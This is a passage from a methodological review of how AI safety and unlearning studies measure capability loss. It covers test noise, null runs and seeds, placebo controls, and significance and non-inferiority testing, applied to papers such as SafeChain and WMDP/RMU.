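Xu and colleagues therefore collected 128 answers per problem and counted a change only when the success rate crossed a band around 50%. Among 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, this reduced the share that appeared to change in the frozen copy from 18.9% to 0.8%. The trained models went through four evaluations instead of two, which gives noise more chances to produce a change. A matching null with four evaluations gave a median of 10 gains and 8 losses. Two self-training methods lost 106 and 88 problems,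 far more than the null, so the losses were real. The method that lost 106 also raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, so the average alone would have hidden its losses.

A single null run can mislead. One of the study's statistics was the share of problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts and later solved at least twice. This share was zero in one frozen comparison but 5.8% across all 110 comparisons among eleven evaluations of the untrained model, and the estimate took about nine evaluations to stabilize. A large study may already have that many, because each of its experiments starts by testing the same untrained model.

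*Phantom Gains* also reports a false alarm about safety. On a test with 10 harmful prompts, self-training appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by 10 points, which means the model answered one more prompt. The drop disappeared on a test with 50 prompts, but that test was still noisy. Three runs on the same stored copies of another self-trained model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the −11.5-point change was statistically significant.

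Part of the problem was that the 200 observations came from 50 prompts answered four times each, and answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Allowing for this raised the standard error from about 3.3 points to about 5. Xu and colleagues conclude that any change in refusals is smaller than about 11 points, but that figure is the test's minimum detectable effect, which is not strictly an upper limit. The confidence interval from the middle run extends to a fall of almost 20 points.

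The same study also found an apparent side benefit on 200 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. One self-trained model gained 10.6 points in the first run, but only 2.0 and 1.5 in two repeats. The untrained model's score alone ranged from 55.0% to 64.5%.

### Positive controls and placebos

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines null runs with positive controls. Its questions measure tendencies rather than abilities, such as whether a model declines to expand its own resources, but the design would work equally well for a mathematics test.

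In the null test, 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. These 40 comparisons are a more demanding check than the four null runs by Kübler and colleagues, because a test with too many false alarms could easily pass all four.

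For the positive control, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 12 points lower (95% interval 8 to 17) than that of a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. Comparing it with this copy instead of the original model separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training itself. The model refused 87% of harmful requests before any training, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. If Kaplan had compared it only with the original, the harmful content would have seemed responsible for the whole 25-point fall. The drop of about 8 points after training on correct advice may be noise, because the test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

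A finding of no change also applies only to the settings tested. When it reasoned first, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave nearly the same answers about self-interest as the reference copy, but it did 30 points worse with reasoning switched off.

Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) shows that a positive control can confirm that a test detects harm without confirming the size of the harm elsewhere. Kaplan tested two versions of a model that stopped computing partway through its layers, and registered their known losses as predictions. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new test used different questions and settings.

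A placebo intervention changes the model by a similar amount but without the intended content, so it can help identify the cause of a real capability loss. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to stop it from obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents. The paper also reports tests with random vectors of matching size, two of which harmed ordinary tasks more than the real one did. This suggests that much of the harm came from disturbing the model at all, which rerunning the unmodified model could not have shown.

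A placebo can stop being a useful control when a model is edited too many times. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) examines methods for rewriting facts stored in a model. Its placebo used the same procedure with mismatched facts. At 100 edits, the placebo reproduced nearly all of one method's apparent effect (0.45 against 0.49), and the researchers removed that result from their main findings. At 1,000 edits, the mismatched facts destroyed the model, so the comparison was no longer informative.

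### Why a rerun understates the noise

A rerun uses the same items, so it measures prediction noise but not data noise. In the study by Kübler and colleagues, the MATH score of the FP8-quantized version fell by 0.94 points, while none of the four null runs moved that score by more than 0.36. A tester who compared the drop only with the null runs would report a loss. But the FP8 version had 424 losses and 377 gains on MATH, which is just short of significance even in a one-sided test of that benchmark alone.

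Quantization changed the model's chances of success on many problems, some up and some down, which adds data noise that a plain rerun lacks. Across all six benchmarks, the standard error of the score difference was 0.07 points for the plain rerun and 0.19 for the FP8 version. A null run is therefore best used to check that the testing system works and to set a minimum for the noise. The threshold for a side effect should come from the flips between the original and the modified model.

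### Training the same model again

Measuring training noise requires repeating the intervention itself with another random seed, which none of these reruns does. Kaplan did this for a few models and found close agreement. Two copies trained on fully harmful advice fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points on self-interest. Xu and colleagues found that the agreement depended on the method. Over three seeds, a method that checks the model's answers against the correct ones raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. A method that relies on the model's own majority vote changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. With only the first seed, the majority-vote method would have appeared to help.

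The largest swing in scores comes from work outside safety. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-item test. The team had previously been interpreting differences between training recipes that were all smaller than this 7.7-point gap. Some of the gap may not reflect a difference in ability, because the lowest-scoring copy didn't use the requested answer format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

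Repeating the same safety training with different seeds has produced smaller differences, at least in the few studies that report them. *DACE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of two safety methods, using three seeds per method. The standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.5 points on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 0.7 on IFEval. *DACE* rightly treats the differences between the two methods on these tests, about 0.1 points or less, as noise. It also concludes that safety training does not reduce performance on them, but both methods could have reduced it by similar amounts, so that conclusion requires a comparison with the model before safety training.

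Other safety studies found more variation:

- *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds for the share of attacks that succeed.
- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three versions of refusal training. The largest gap was 2.3 points for unsafe answers, but 8.0 points for wrongly refused questions on XSTest.
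- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a small Llama model on harmless data. Depending on the seed, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82. This was the most extreme case, and randomness in the answers contributed to the gap.

There is less evidence on general abilities. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods of training a model on preferred answers, including some that developers also use for safety. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three seeds per method, the standard deviations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points.

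Results on unlearning conflict. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that some methods produced nearly the full range of possible outcomes over five seeds, including on a measure of the model's remaining usefulness. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) found a standard deviation of at most 0.010 in its own method's overall score. The first study varied the training of the model before unlearning, which may explain part of the difference.

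These estimates are uncertain. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. The three-seed results for safety training therefore can't rule out occasional bad copies like the one Kirouane and Petrocheilos found.

A developer who releases one model needs to test only that copy for losses, but a claim about a method requires several copies. If the standard deviation between copies is 2 points and the original model's score is known precisely, detecting an average loss of 3 points with 80% power takes about six copies. Detecting a 3-point difference between two methods at the same power takes about eight copies of each. The standard deviation in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 3.2-point difference with 90% power would take about 40 copies per method.

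Few safety teams can afford to repeat their training runs. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a safety training method for reasoning models, averages eight answers per prompt on its reasoning benchmarks, which reduces prediction noise. But it reports no error bars across training runs, citing the cost of training several models at each size.

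## Safety training of reasoning models: one dataset, opposite conclusions

The first two papers to train models on the SafeChain dataset disagreed about whether the training harms reasoning. A third paper from 2025 reported mostly small losses. Noise explains part of the disagreement. The rest probably comes from differences in how the three teams trained their models.

### Three recipes for one dataset

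*SafeChain* started with 50,000 prompts, half of them harmful. R1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter relative of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered each prompt five times with written-out reasoning. *SafeChain* kept a prompt only if a classifier judged all five answers safe, which left 40,000 examples. Of these, 55% were harmless requests, which probably help a model keep its ordinary behavior.

Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of the harmful examples and no harmless ones, for five passes. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained on SafeChain for a single pass because they had seen longer training substantially damage reasoning. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, was a tenth of Huang and colleagues'. These are different interventions, so *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues,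 2026) treats the 40,000-example and 1,000-example versions as separate baselines.

### Does SafeChain's own table show preservation?

SafeChain tested R1-7B and R1-8B, two smaller models from the same family as R1-70B, on three mathematics and three coding benchmarks. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero.

| Benchmark | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
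|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 39.0% | 63.4% | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| MBPP (coding) | 38.9% | 49.7% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3% | 39.6% | 40.4% | 40.5% |

Eight of the 12 changes are gains and three are losses. Whether this counts as preservation depends on the equivalence margin. By the rule of thumb for single runs, the 95% interval for R1-7B on GSM8K goes from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.6, which supports the claim of preservation if the margin is five points. On AIME, the interval goes from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 11, which is too wide to show whether capability was preserved. For R1-8B on MATH500, it goes from a loss of 6.5 points to a loss of 0.3. This is weak evidence that the training harmed capability, though the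 paper reports no such harm.

The team also ran a positive control. They trained both models on the same prompts with short answers from GPT-3.5, and LiveCodeBench scores fell by more than 20 points. R1-8B also lost 16.6 points on MATH500, or 83 problems. So these two benchmarks could detect serious damage, and SafeChain did not cause damage on that scale. AIME did not detect the damage from the short answers. R1-7B scored 33.3% after either kind of training, and R1-8B stayed at 16.7% after training on the short answers.

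The large gains are harder to believe than the small losses. R1-7B went from 64 to 104 correct answers on HumanEval's 164 tasks, a net gain that is statistically significant however many items flipped. But Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured the unmodified R1-7B at 89.6% on HumanEval, so the starting score of 39.0% looks far too low. R1-8B rose from 5 to 13 AIME problems in the SafeChain paper, but *ThinkSafe*, with eight answers per problem, reports a fall from 47.5% to 41.7% for the same model and dataset. The two papers' scores are close after training but differ by 31 points before it.

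Sampling at temperature zero may explain the apparent side benefit, since it can trap reasoning models in repetition. SafeChain penalised repetition on the coding tests for this reason, but not on the mathematics tests. If the original model got stuck more often than the trained one, part of the apparent benefit comes from repetition lowering the original model's score.

### What Huang and colleagues' totals can settle

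Huang and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, their own dataset with the one-line reasoning. Converted into items, their results for this model are:

| Benchmark | Items | Right before | Right after SafeChain | Right after DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 116 | 102 | 70 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 458 | 437 | 244 |

These totals do not show how many items flipped, but they do limit the number. SafeChain's AIME loss of three cannot be significant by McNemar's test, however many items flipped. Its GPQA loss of 14 questions is significant only if fewer than about 51 flipped, since 14/√51 = 1.96. The exact test is stricter and allows at most 44. The rule of thumb predicts 49 flips, so the GPQA loss is borderline.

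MATH500 gives firmer evidence because the original model missed only 42 problems. In the worst case for Huang and colleagues' claim, the safety-trained model solved all 42 and failed 63 that the original had solved, which gives 105 flips and a p-value of about 0.05. A model that was no better than before would be unlikely to solve every problem the original had missed. With the 47 flips that the rule of thumb predicts, the loss is 3.1 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.002.

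Pooling the three benchmarks shows, even without item-level results, that the safety-trained copy of this one model really did do worse. Its net loss is 38 of 728 items. Given the totals, at most 304 items could have flipped (21 on AIME, 178 on GPQA and 105 on MATH500). Even with that many flips, the loss is 38/√304 = 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03. With the predicted number of flips, it is 3.7 standard errors.

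Huang and colleagues summarise the damage differently, as a 7.09-point fall in the average of the three percentages. That average gives 30 AIME problems the same weight as 500 MATH500 problems, and AIME contributes about 84% of its variance. The fall is only 2.2 standard errors by the rule of thumb, so including AIME, the noisiest benchmark, in the average made a fairly strong result look weaker.

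Results for the other models in the study are less consistent. After training on the SafeChain examples, LIMO32B's score on GPQA fell by 16 questions (98 to 82), which is significant if fewer than 67 questions switched between right and wrong. DeepSeek32B lost only two (110 to 108). Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost fewer because a DeepSeek model wrote the training answers. This is plausible, but the difference between losing 14 questions and losing two is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the data can't really support an explanation. Nor did the training make every model safer. LIMO32B gave harmful answers to 29.5% of harmful questions before the training and 30.5% after.

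### Direct refusal and the size of the tax

The losses from DirectRefusal are much larger. s1.1-32B solved 214 fewer problems on MATH500 and answered 46 fewer GPQA questions correctly. The other two models answered 30 and 29 fewer GPQA questions correctly. All four losses are significant even if as many answers flipped between right and wrong as the totals allow. AIME is the only benchmark where chance could still explain the result. The fall there from 12 solved problems to 4 is significant only if the trained model solved at most two problems that the original had missed.

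*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on s1.1-32B with the same main training settings. The lead researcher of the original study coauthored this paper.

| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12 to 4 | 8 to 6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 116 to 70 | 119 to 70 |
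| MATH500 | 458 to 244 | 463 to 372 |

The unmodified model solved 12 AIME problems in one study and 8 in the other. That four-problem difference, with no intervention, is larger than the three-problem drop attributed to SafeChain. The GPQA loss replicated almost exactly. The MATH500 loss also replicated, but it was less than half the size, at 91 problems instead of 214. The two trained copies' MATH500 scores differ by 128 problems, about 12 standard errors, which is too much to be explained by test noise alone. The cause could be the training seed, the marking, or the cap of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) that Xie and colleagues put on answers.

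Gentler training reduces the loss in reasoning scores much further. *ThinkSafe* trained seven models on DirectRefusal using LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Average reasoning scores fell by 0.2 to 4.7 points on six models and rose on the seventh, compared with a 31-point drop in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The models also differed, so LoRA may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 31-point drop came from a particular training setup, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of refusal training in general.

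### Forty differences in one table

Jia and colleagues compared five kinds of safety training on two models and four reasoning benchmarks. Three of the five are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, on the datasets R2D-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1. CPO trains on contrasts between safe and unsafe reasoning. The fifth is their own reinforcement learning (RL) method, which rewards safe answers to the STAR-1 prompts. Subtracting each original model's scores gives 40 differences, in percentage points:

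| Model and training | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-7B** | | | | |
| R2D-R1 | −2.71 | −5.20 | −6.66 | −1.14 |
| SafeChain | −0.76 | −0.95 | −3.70 | −1.88 |
| STAR-1 | −1.70 | −0.20 | +0.58 | +1.35 |
| CPO | −1.39 | −1.25 | −4.63 | −2.66 |
| RL method | +0.44 | +0.30 | +3.23 | +1.62 |
| *Threshold, one run* | 7.0 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 16.5 |
| *Threshold, run noise only* | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
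| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| R2D-R1 | −7.70 | −4.70 | −14.17 | −4.53 |
| SafeChain | −2.52 | −1.40 | −6.62 | −1.51 |
| STAR-1 | +0.26 | −0.90 | +0.47 | +1.98 |
| CPO | −5.99 | −0.85 | −5.89 | +1.72 |
| RL method | −1.20 | 0.00 | +0.94 | +3.54 |
| *Threshold, one run* | 6.8 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| *Threshold, run noise only* | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Of the 40 scores, 27 fell, 12 rose and one did not change. Only three differences exceed the one-run thresholds, which come from the rule of thumb and assume one answer per item. All three are losses and come from R2D-R1. The 3.23-point gain on AIME 2024 corresponds to about one problem out of 30.

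This standard is too strict, though, because the scores are averages over repeated runs. We can infer the number of runs from the decimals. One answer to each of AIME's 30 problems cannot produce a score of 46.30%, but 64 answers to each can, with 889 correct out of 1,920. By the same reasoning, the models answered each GPQA question eight times and each MATH500 problem four times.

The second set of thresholds assumes that all the noise comes from randomness in the answers, so 64 answers per problem make the AIME threshold eight times smaller, or 2.2 points. R1-7B's single runs on AIME lead to the same figure. Their standard deviation is 6.3 points, so an average of 64 runs would vary by 6.3/8 = 0.8 points and the difference between two such averages by 1.1. The threshold is twice that difference's standard deviation. With these thresholds, 20 of the 40 differences are significant, and 18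 of those are losses. The two gains are the RL method's results on AIME 2024 with R1-7B and on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B.

But a claim about mathematical reasoning must also account for data noise, which these thresholds leave out. Based on Wang's measurements, the data part of the standard error might be about a sixth to a half of the prediction part. If it was a half, six differences remain significant, all of them losses: four from R2D-R1, one from CPO, and SafeChain's 1.40-point loss on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. If it was a sixth, the AIME thresholds for the two gains are about 3.7 and 3.6 points, so the gains of 3.23 and 3.54 points still fall just short.

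### Multiple comparisons and selective emphasis

Forty comparisons at the 5% level produce two false alarms on average when nothing has changed. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 40 tests a difference must be 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant.

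After the Bonferroni correction, R2D-R1's two losses on MATH500 remain significant, at 3.8 and 4.4 standard errors even by the one-run rule. Its GPQA loss with Qwen3-8B, at 2.2, does not. If run noise is the only noise, about a dozen losses remain significant, but neither of the RL method's gains does. The correction accounts for the best result being picked from 40, but it can be too strict when tests overlap, as they do here, so a result that fails it may still be real.

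Jia and colleagues call the AIME 2024 gain of 3.23 points "particularly notable". They cite STAR-1's loss of 1.70 points on GPQA as an example of the harm done by supervised fine-tuning, but that loss is within even the narrowest threshold. For Qwen3-8B, they list the three benchmarks on which the RL method scored highest and leave out GPQA, where it scored below both the original model and STAR-1. They also describe SafeChain's scores on R1-7B as far below the original model's, but the average loss was 1.8 points, and SafeChain did better than STAR-1 on GPQA.

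The table reports all the numbers correctly, but picking out the largest gain afterwards makes noise look like an effect. Of the 40 differences, 20 are in AIME scores. With data noise at a sixth of the prediction noise, each of these has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If no method had any effect and the 20 differences were independent, the largest gain among them would average 3.5 points, about the same as the largest gain in the table, 3.54.

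The differences are not independent, because all five methods share the same baseline. If the baseline score is too high or too low by chance, all five differences shift in the same direction. *ThinkSafe* contains a likely example. All six safety methods in its table scored 7 to 11 points higher on GPQA than the original Qwen3-8B, which scored 50.7%. Jia and colleagues measured the same original model at 59.5%. A single low baseline would produce all six gains, so their close agreement does not count as replication.

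The results still support the more modest claim that the RL method probably avoided serious damage. With the data part at half, the intervals on MATH500 rule out a loss of more than about 1.2 points for either model. The abstract's phrase "maintained reasoning" is therefore fair, at least for mathematics. The evidence that RL beats supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts is weaker. The RL method scored higher than STAR-1 in seven of eight comparisons, but by at most 2.7 points, and each method appears to have had one training run per model.

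### The same model in three laboratories

R1-7B is the best place to look for SafeChain's effect, since three teams trained it on this data and published the scores.

| Team | Answers per AIME problem | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeChain* | 1 | 40.0 to 33.3 | 83.4 to 83.6 | not tested |
| Jia and colleagues | 64 | 46.3 to 42.6 | 92.0 to 91.1 | 49.2 to 48.5 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 8 | 49.6 to 49.2 | 90.2 to 91.5 | 46.7 to 46.8 |

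*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also tested SafeChain on R1-7B, with one answer per item. It describes the scores as comparable to the original model's, with marginal improvements on some benchmarks.

Together, these results suggest that training on SafeChain lowers R1-7B's scores little or not at all on MATH500 and GPQA, and perhaps by a few points on AIME. Reported scores for the unmodified model vary much more, from 40.0% here to 56.7% in Sun and colleagues' paper on AIME, and from 83.4% to 92.8% on MATH500. Comparing one team's trained model with another team's baseline could therefore show a large loss or a large gain.

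The R1-7B result does not carry over to other models. In *ThinkSafe*, SafeChain lowered the average of four benchmarks by 5.1 points on Qwen3-0.6B, 3.9 on Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 on R1-8B, while the averages of the other four models changed by between −0.5 and +2.6. With eight answers per item, some losses on individual benchmarks are well outside the noise, such as Qwen3-0.6B's fall from 71.7% to 62.4% on MATH500. The two 2025 conclusions, that SafeChain training preserves reasoning and that it degrades reasoning, can both be right for the models and recipes behind them, but neither holds in general.

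### Claims to reduce the tax in 2026

Xie and colleagues blame the tax on training data that sounds unlike the model, so they have the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it is trained on them. On s1.1-7B, ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the average score on four benchmarks from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it to 48.7%. The difference between the two methods is far larger than test noise. Rewriting reduces the tax but doesn't remove it. On MATH500, the original model solved 407 problems, compared with 51 after ordinary training and 328 after training on the rewritten examples.

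The smaller improvement in the same table is less convincing. For the STAR-1 dataset, rewriting raised the average score from 40.7% to 44.1%. The model answered about 100 more questions correctly across GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 11.0% to 7.6%, a loss of about 400 of 12,032 questions and nearly 13 standard errors. The average rose because it weights each benchmark equally, whereas pooling the questions gives a clear net loss. Neither summary is much use, because MMLU-Pro scores around or below the 10% expected from guessing suggest that many answers were missing or unreadable.

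Training noise may also be large in these experiments. The paper varies the number of DirectRefusal examples in one experiment and the share of rewritten examples in another. Both experiments include a model trained on 600 ordinary examples, but one apparently scored 16.4% and the other 29.0%. If both figures come from the same test, two models with nominally the same training differ by almost 13 points. Judging the smaller margins would require repeated training runs.

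In a side experiment with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, training on rewritten examples raised s1.1-7B's safety score from 38.3% to 98.7%. Its four reasoning scores changed by +5.0, −0.6, +1.9 and −0.5 points, none of them significant. By the one-run rule, the intervals exclude a loss of more than about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 0.2 on GSM8K and 4 on MATH500. This is good evidence that the loss of reasoning ability, if any, was small, but it comes from only one trained copy.

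Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their method effectively eliminates the tax. At each training step, the method compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning, and removes any part of the first that conflicts with the second. This guarantees only that a very small step does no harm on the reasoning problems in the training data. The paper's own bound on the total tax is above zero and grows with the size and number of steps.

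The test scores neither confirm nor refute elimination. With R1-7B, the average of five benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which matches 66 and 56 tasks solved out of 166. That drop is not statistically significant, but its interval runs from a 13-point loss to a 1-point gain. AIME scores rose by one problem for two models and stayed the same for the third.

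MMLU is the only benchmark in the set large enough to detect small changes. Scores on it fell by 1.4 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.1 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.3 on the full DeepSeek-R1, but rose by 1.8 on R1-7B. If the team used all 14,042 questions, each of these changes is more than three standard errors. The evidence for the mechanism itself is borderline. Without the gradient correction, the MATH500 score was 2.5 points lower, or about two standard errors, and the model solved two fewer LiveCodeBench tasks.

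In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim only that their method maintains general ability. It stops a model where its reasoning turns unsafe, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to recover from there. With 16 answers per problem, AIME 2024 scores rose by 1.0, 2.7 and 2.3 points on the three models tested. None of these gains exceeds the run-noise threshold of about 4.5 points. The average gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +4.6. This supports their claim, because it makes a meaningful loss on these 30 problems unlikely.

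Two other papers report side benefits too large for run noise to explain. *ThinkSafe* trains a model on safe answers that the model itself generated, and R1-1.5B's AIME score rose from 51 to 79 correct answers out of 240. Counting only run noise, this gain is 4.1 standard errors and remains significant after correction for the 28 comparisons between the method and the original models. With the data part of the noise set at half, the gain falls to 2.6 standard errors and is no longer significant after the correction. The gain is probably real for these 30 problems but uncertain for others.

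*Safin-1* (2026) reports gains on AIME 2025 of 8.0 and 8.2 points over two matched Qwen3.5 models, with 64 answers per problem. Both gains exceed seven standard errors of run noise, and both are at least close to significant even with the data part of the noise set at half. On GPQA, the smaller model gained two questions and the larger one gained 13, from 128 to 141. The gain of 13 is significant only if fewer than about 44 questions flipped, and the rule of thumb gives 43. The AIME gains are the strongest evidence of a side benefit among these papers, but their cause is unclear. Safin-1 builds safety into the model through a new memory mechanism, and a comparison with Qwen3.5 cannot separate the effect of the safety training from that of the mechanism or any other training the model received.

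## Unlearning, data filtering, steering and preference training: claims of no loss

Papers on unlearning, data filtering, steering and preference training mostly claim that the model kept its general abilities. Their usual evidence is that benchmark scores were similar before and after the intervention. This evidence is weaker when the test could have missed a larger loss.

### Testing for no meaningful loss

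Suppose an intervention lowers a model's accuracy by five points, and a tester compares the two versions on 100 questions. If 24% of the answers flip between right and wrong, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the loss will not be statistically significant about five times in six. In each of those cases, a tester who reads "not significant" as "no loss" would be wrong.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no loss. The tester fixes an equivalence margin Δ in advance and starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least that large. If d is the score after the intervention minus the score before, the evidence overturns that assumption when

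d − 1.96 × SE > −Δ

so the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above −Δ. An equivalence test also requires d + 1.96 × SE < Δ, which rules out a meaningful gain as well. For side costs, non-inferiority is usually enough. Many researchers use 90% intervals for these tests, which allow a 5% chance of error on each side. The 95% intervals used here allow 2.5%.

With these tests, a claim of no loss is harder to support on a small, noisy benchmark. If the true change is zero, a non-inferiority test needs a margin of at least 2.8 standard errors to succeed 80% of the time, the same multiple as for the minimum detectable effect. An equivalence test needs a margin of about 3.2 standard errors. The table gives the smallest workable margin for non-inferiority, in percentage points. The 24% column follows the rule of thumb for a model with 60% accuracy, and the 10% column suits a lightly edited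 model.

| Items | 24% of items flip | 10% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| 300 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 1.2 | 0.7 |

If the intervention really costs half the margin, the tester needs four times as many items.

The margin is a judgment about how much loss would matter, since no formula supplies it. One sensible way to choose it is to look at the gap between the model and a weaker one that users already know. Kaplan sets equivalence bounds before the test and, when the test detects no change, reports how large a change it could have missed. The studies below mostly don't report this, leaving readers to work it out.

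### RMU on a large test and a small one

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU retrains a few layers of the model to minimize the sum of two quantities:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small when hazardous text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, pushes the model's internal activity far along a fixed random direction, which later layers can't process. The retain loss is small when ordinary Wikipedia text produces the same activity as before unlearning. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses.

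On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Li and colleagues checked general ability with MMLU and with the 80-item chat benchmark MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge. They report one unlearned copy of each model:

| Model | MMLU | Change (95% interval) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% to 57.1% | −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.2) | 7.33 to 7.10 |
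| Yi-34B | 72.6% to 70.6% | −2.0 (−2.7 to −1.3) | 7.65 to 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2% to 67.1% | −1.1 (−1.9 to −0.3) | 8.30 to 8.17 |

The intervals follow the rule of thumb for 14,042 items. All three lie below zero, so RMU probably reduced each model's general knowledge. With a margin of two points, Zephyr-7B and Mixtral still pass the non-inferiority test because their losses are small, but Yi-34B fails. With a margin of one point, all three fail.

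MT-Bench has too few questions to support a similar conclusion. The paper gives no error bars, but Anand's variance estimates imply a standard error of about 0.23 points for the difference between two systems. This excludes any general preference the judge has for one of them. Zephyr-7B's change of −0.23 then has an interval from −0.69 to +0.23. A loss of 0.69 would be more than twice the original gap between Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, a model with almost five times as many parameters. Differences between two versions of one model should vary less than differences between two random systems, so the true interval is probably narrower. At Anand's noise level, showing that the loss is below 0.2 points would take about 850 questions.

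MT-Bench can still reveal a severe loss of conversational ability that multiple-choice questions miss. SCRUB, an older unlearning method that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only 7 points, to 51.2%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

### Losses next to the removed knowledge

A model's average over MMLU's 57 subjects can stay almost level while its score on one subject falls sharply. Virology makes up only 166 of the 14,042 questions, so if Zephyr-7B's virology accuracy fell from its original 52% to chance, its overall score would drop by only 0.3 points.

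This is close to what happened. The paper's subject scores below come from CUT, a predecessor of RMU with similar performance according to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. Converted into right answers, they are:

| Subject | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 87 to 38 | 94 to 46 |
| Computer security | 100 | 63 to 50 | 84 to 46 |
| College biology | 144 | 94 to 93 | 127 to 118 |
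| College computer science | 100 | 50 to 47 | 67 to 52 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.5% to 57.0% | 72.9% to 69.0% |

Both virology losses, and Yi-34B's loss in computer security, are significant no matter how many answers flipped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU greatly reduced performance in these two subjects. They attribute this to the Wikipedia text in the retain loss, which gives no information about which parts of virology to keep.

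The results for the college subjects are harder to interpret. Zephyr-7B lost only one biology question, but the interval runs from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 7, so the result does not rule out a sizable loss. Yi-34B lost 15 computer science questions, which is about three standard errors by the rule of thumb. That loss conflicts with the original abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which says that CUT maintained general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science. The published abstract makes the same claim for RMU.

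Yi-34B's losses also extended beyond neighbouring subjects. Its overall score fell by 3.9 points, or roughly 550 questions, and the four subjects in the table account for only 110 of them.

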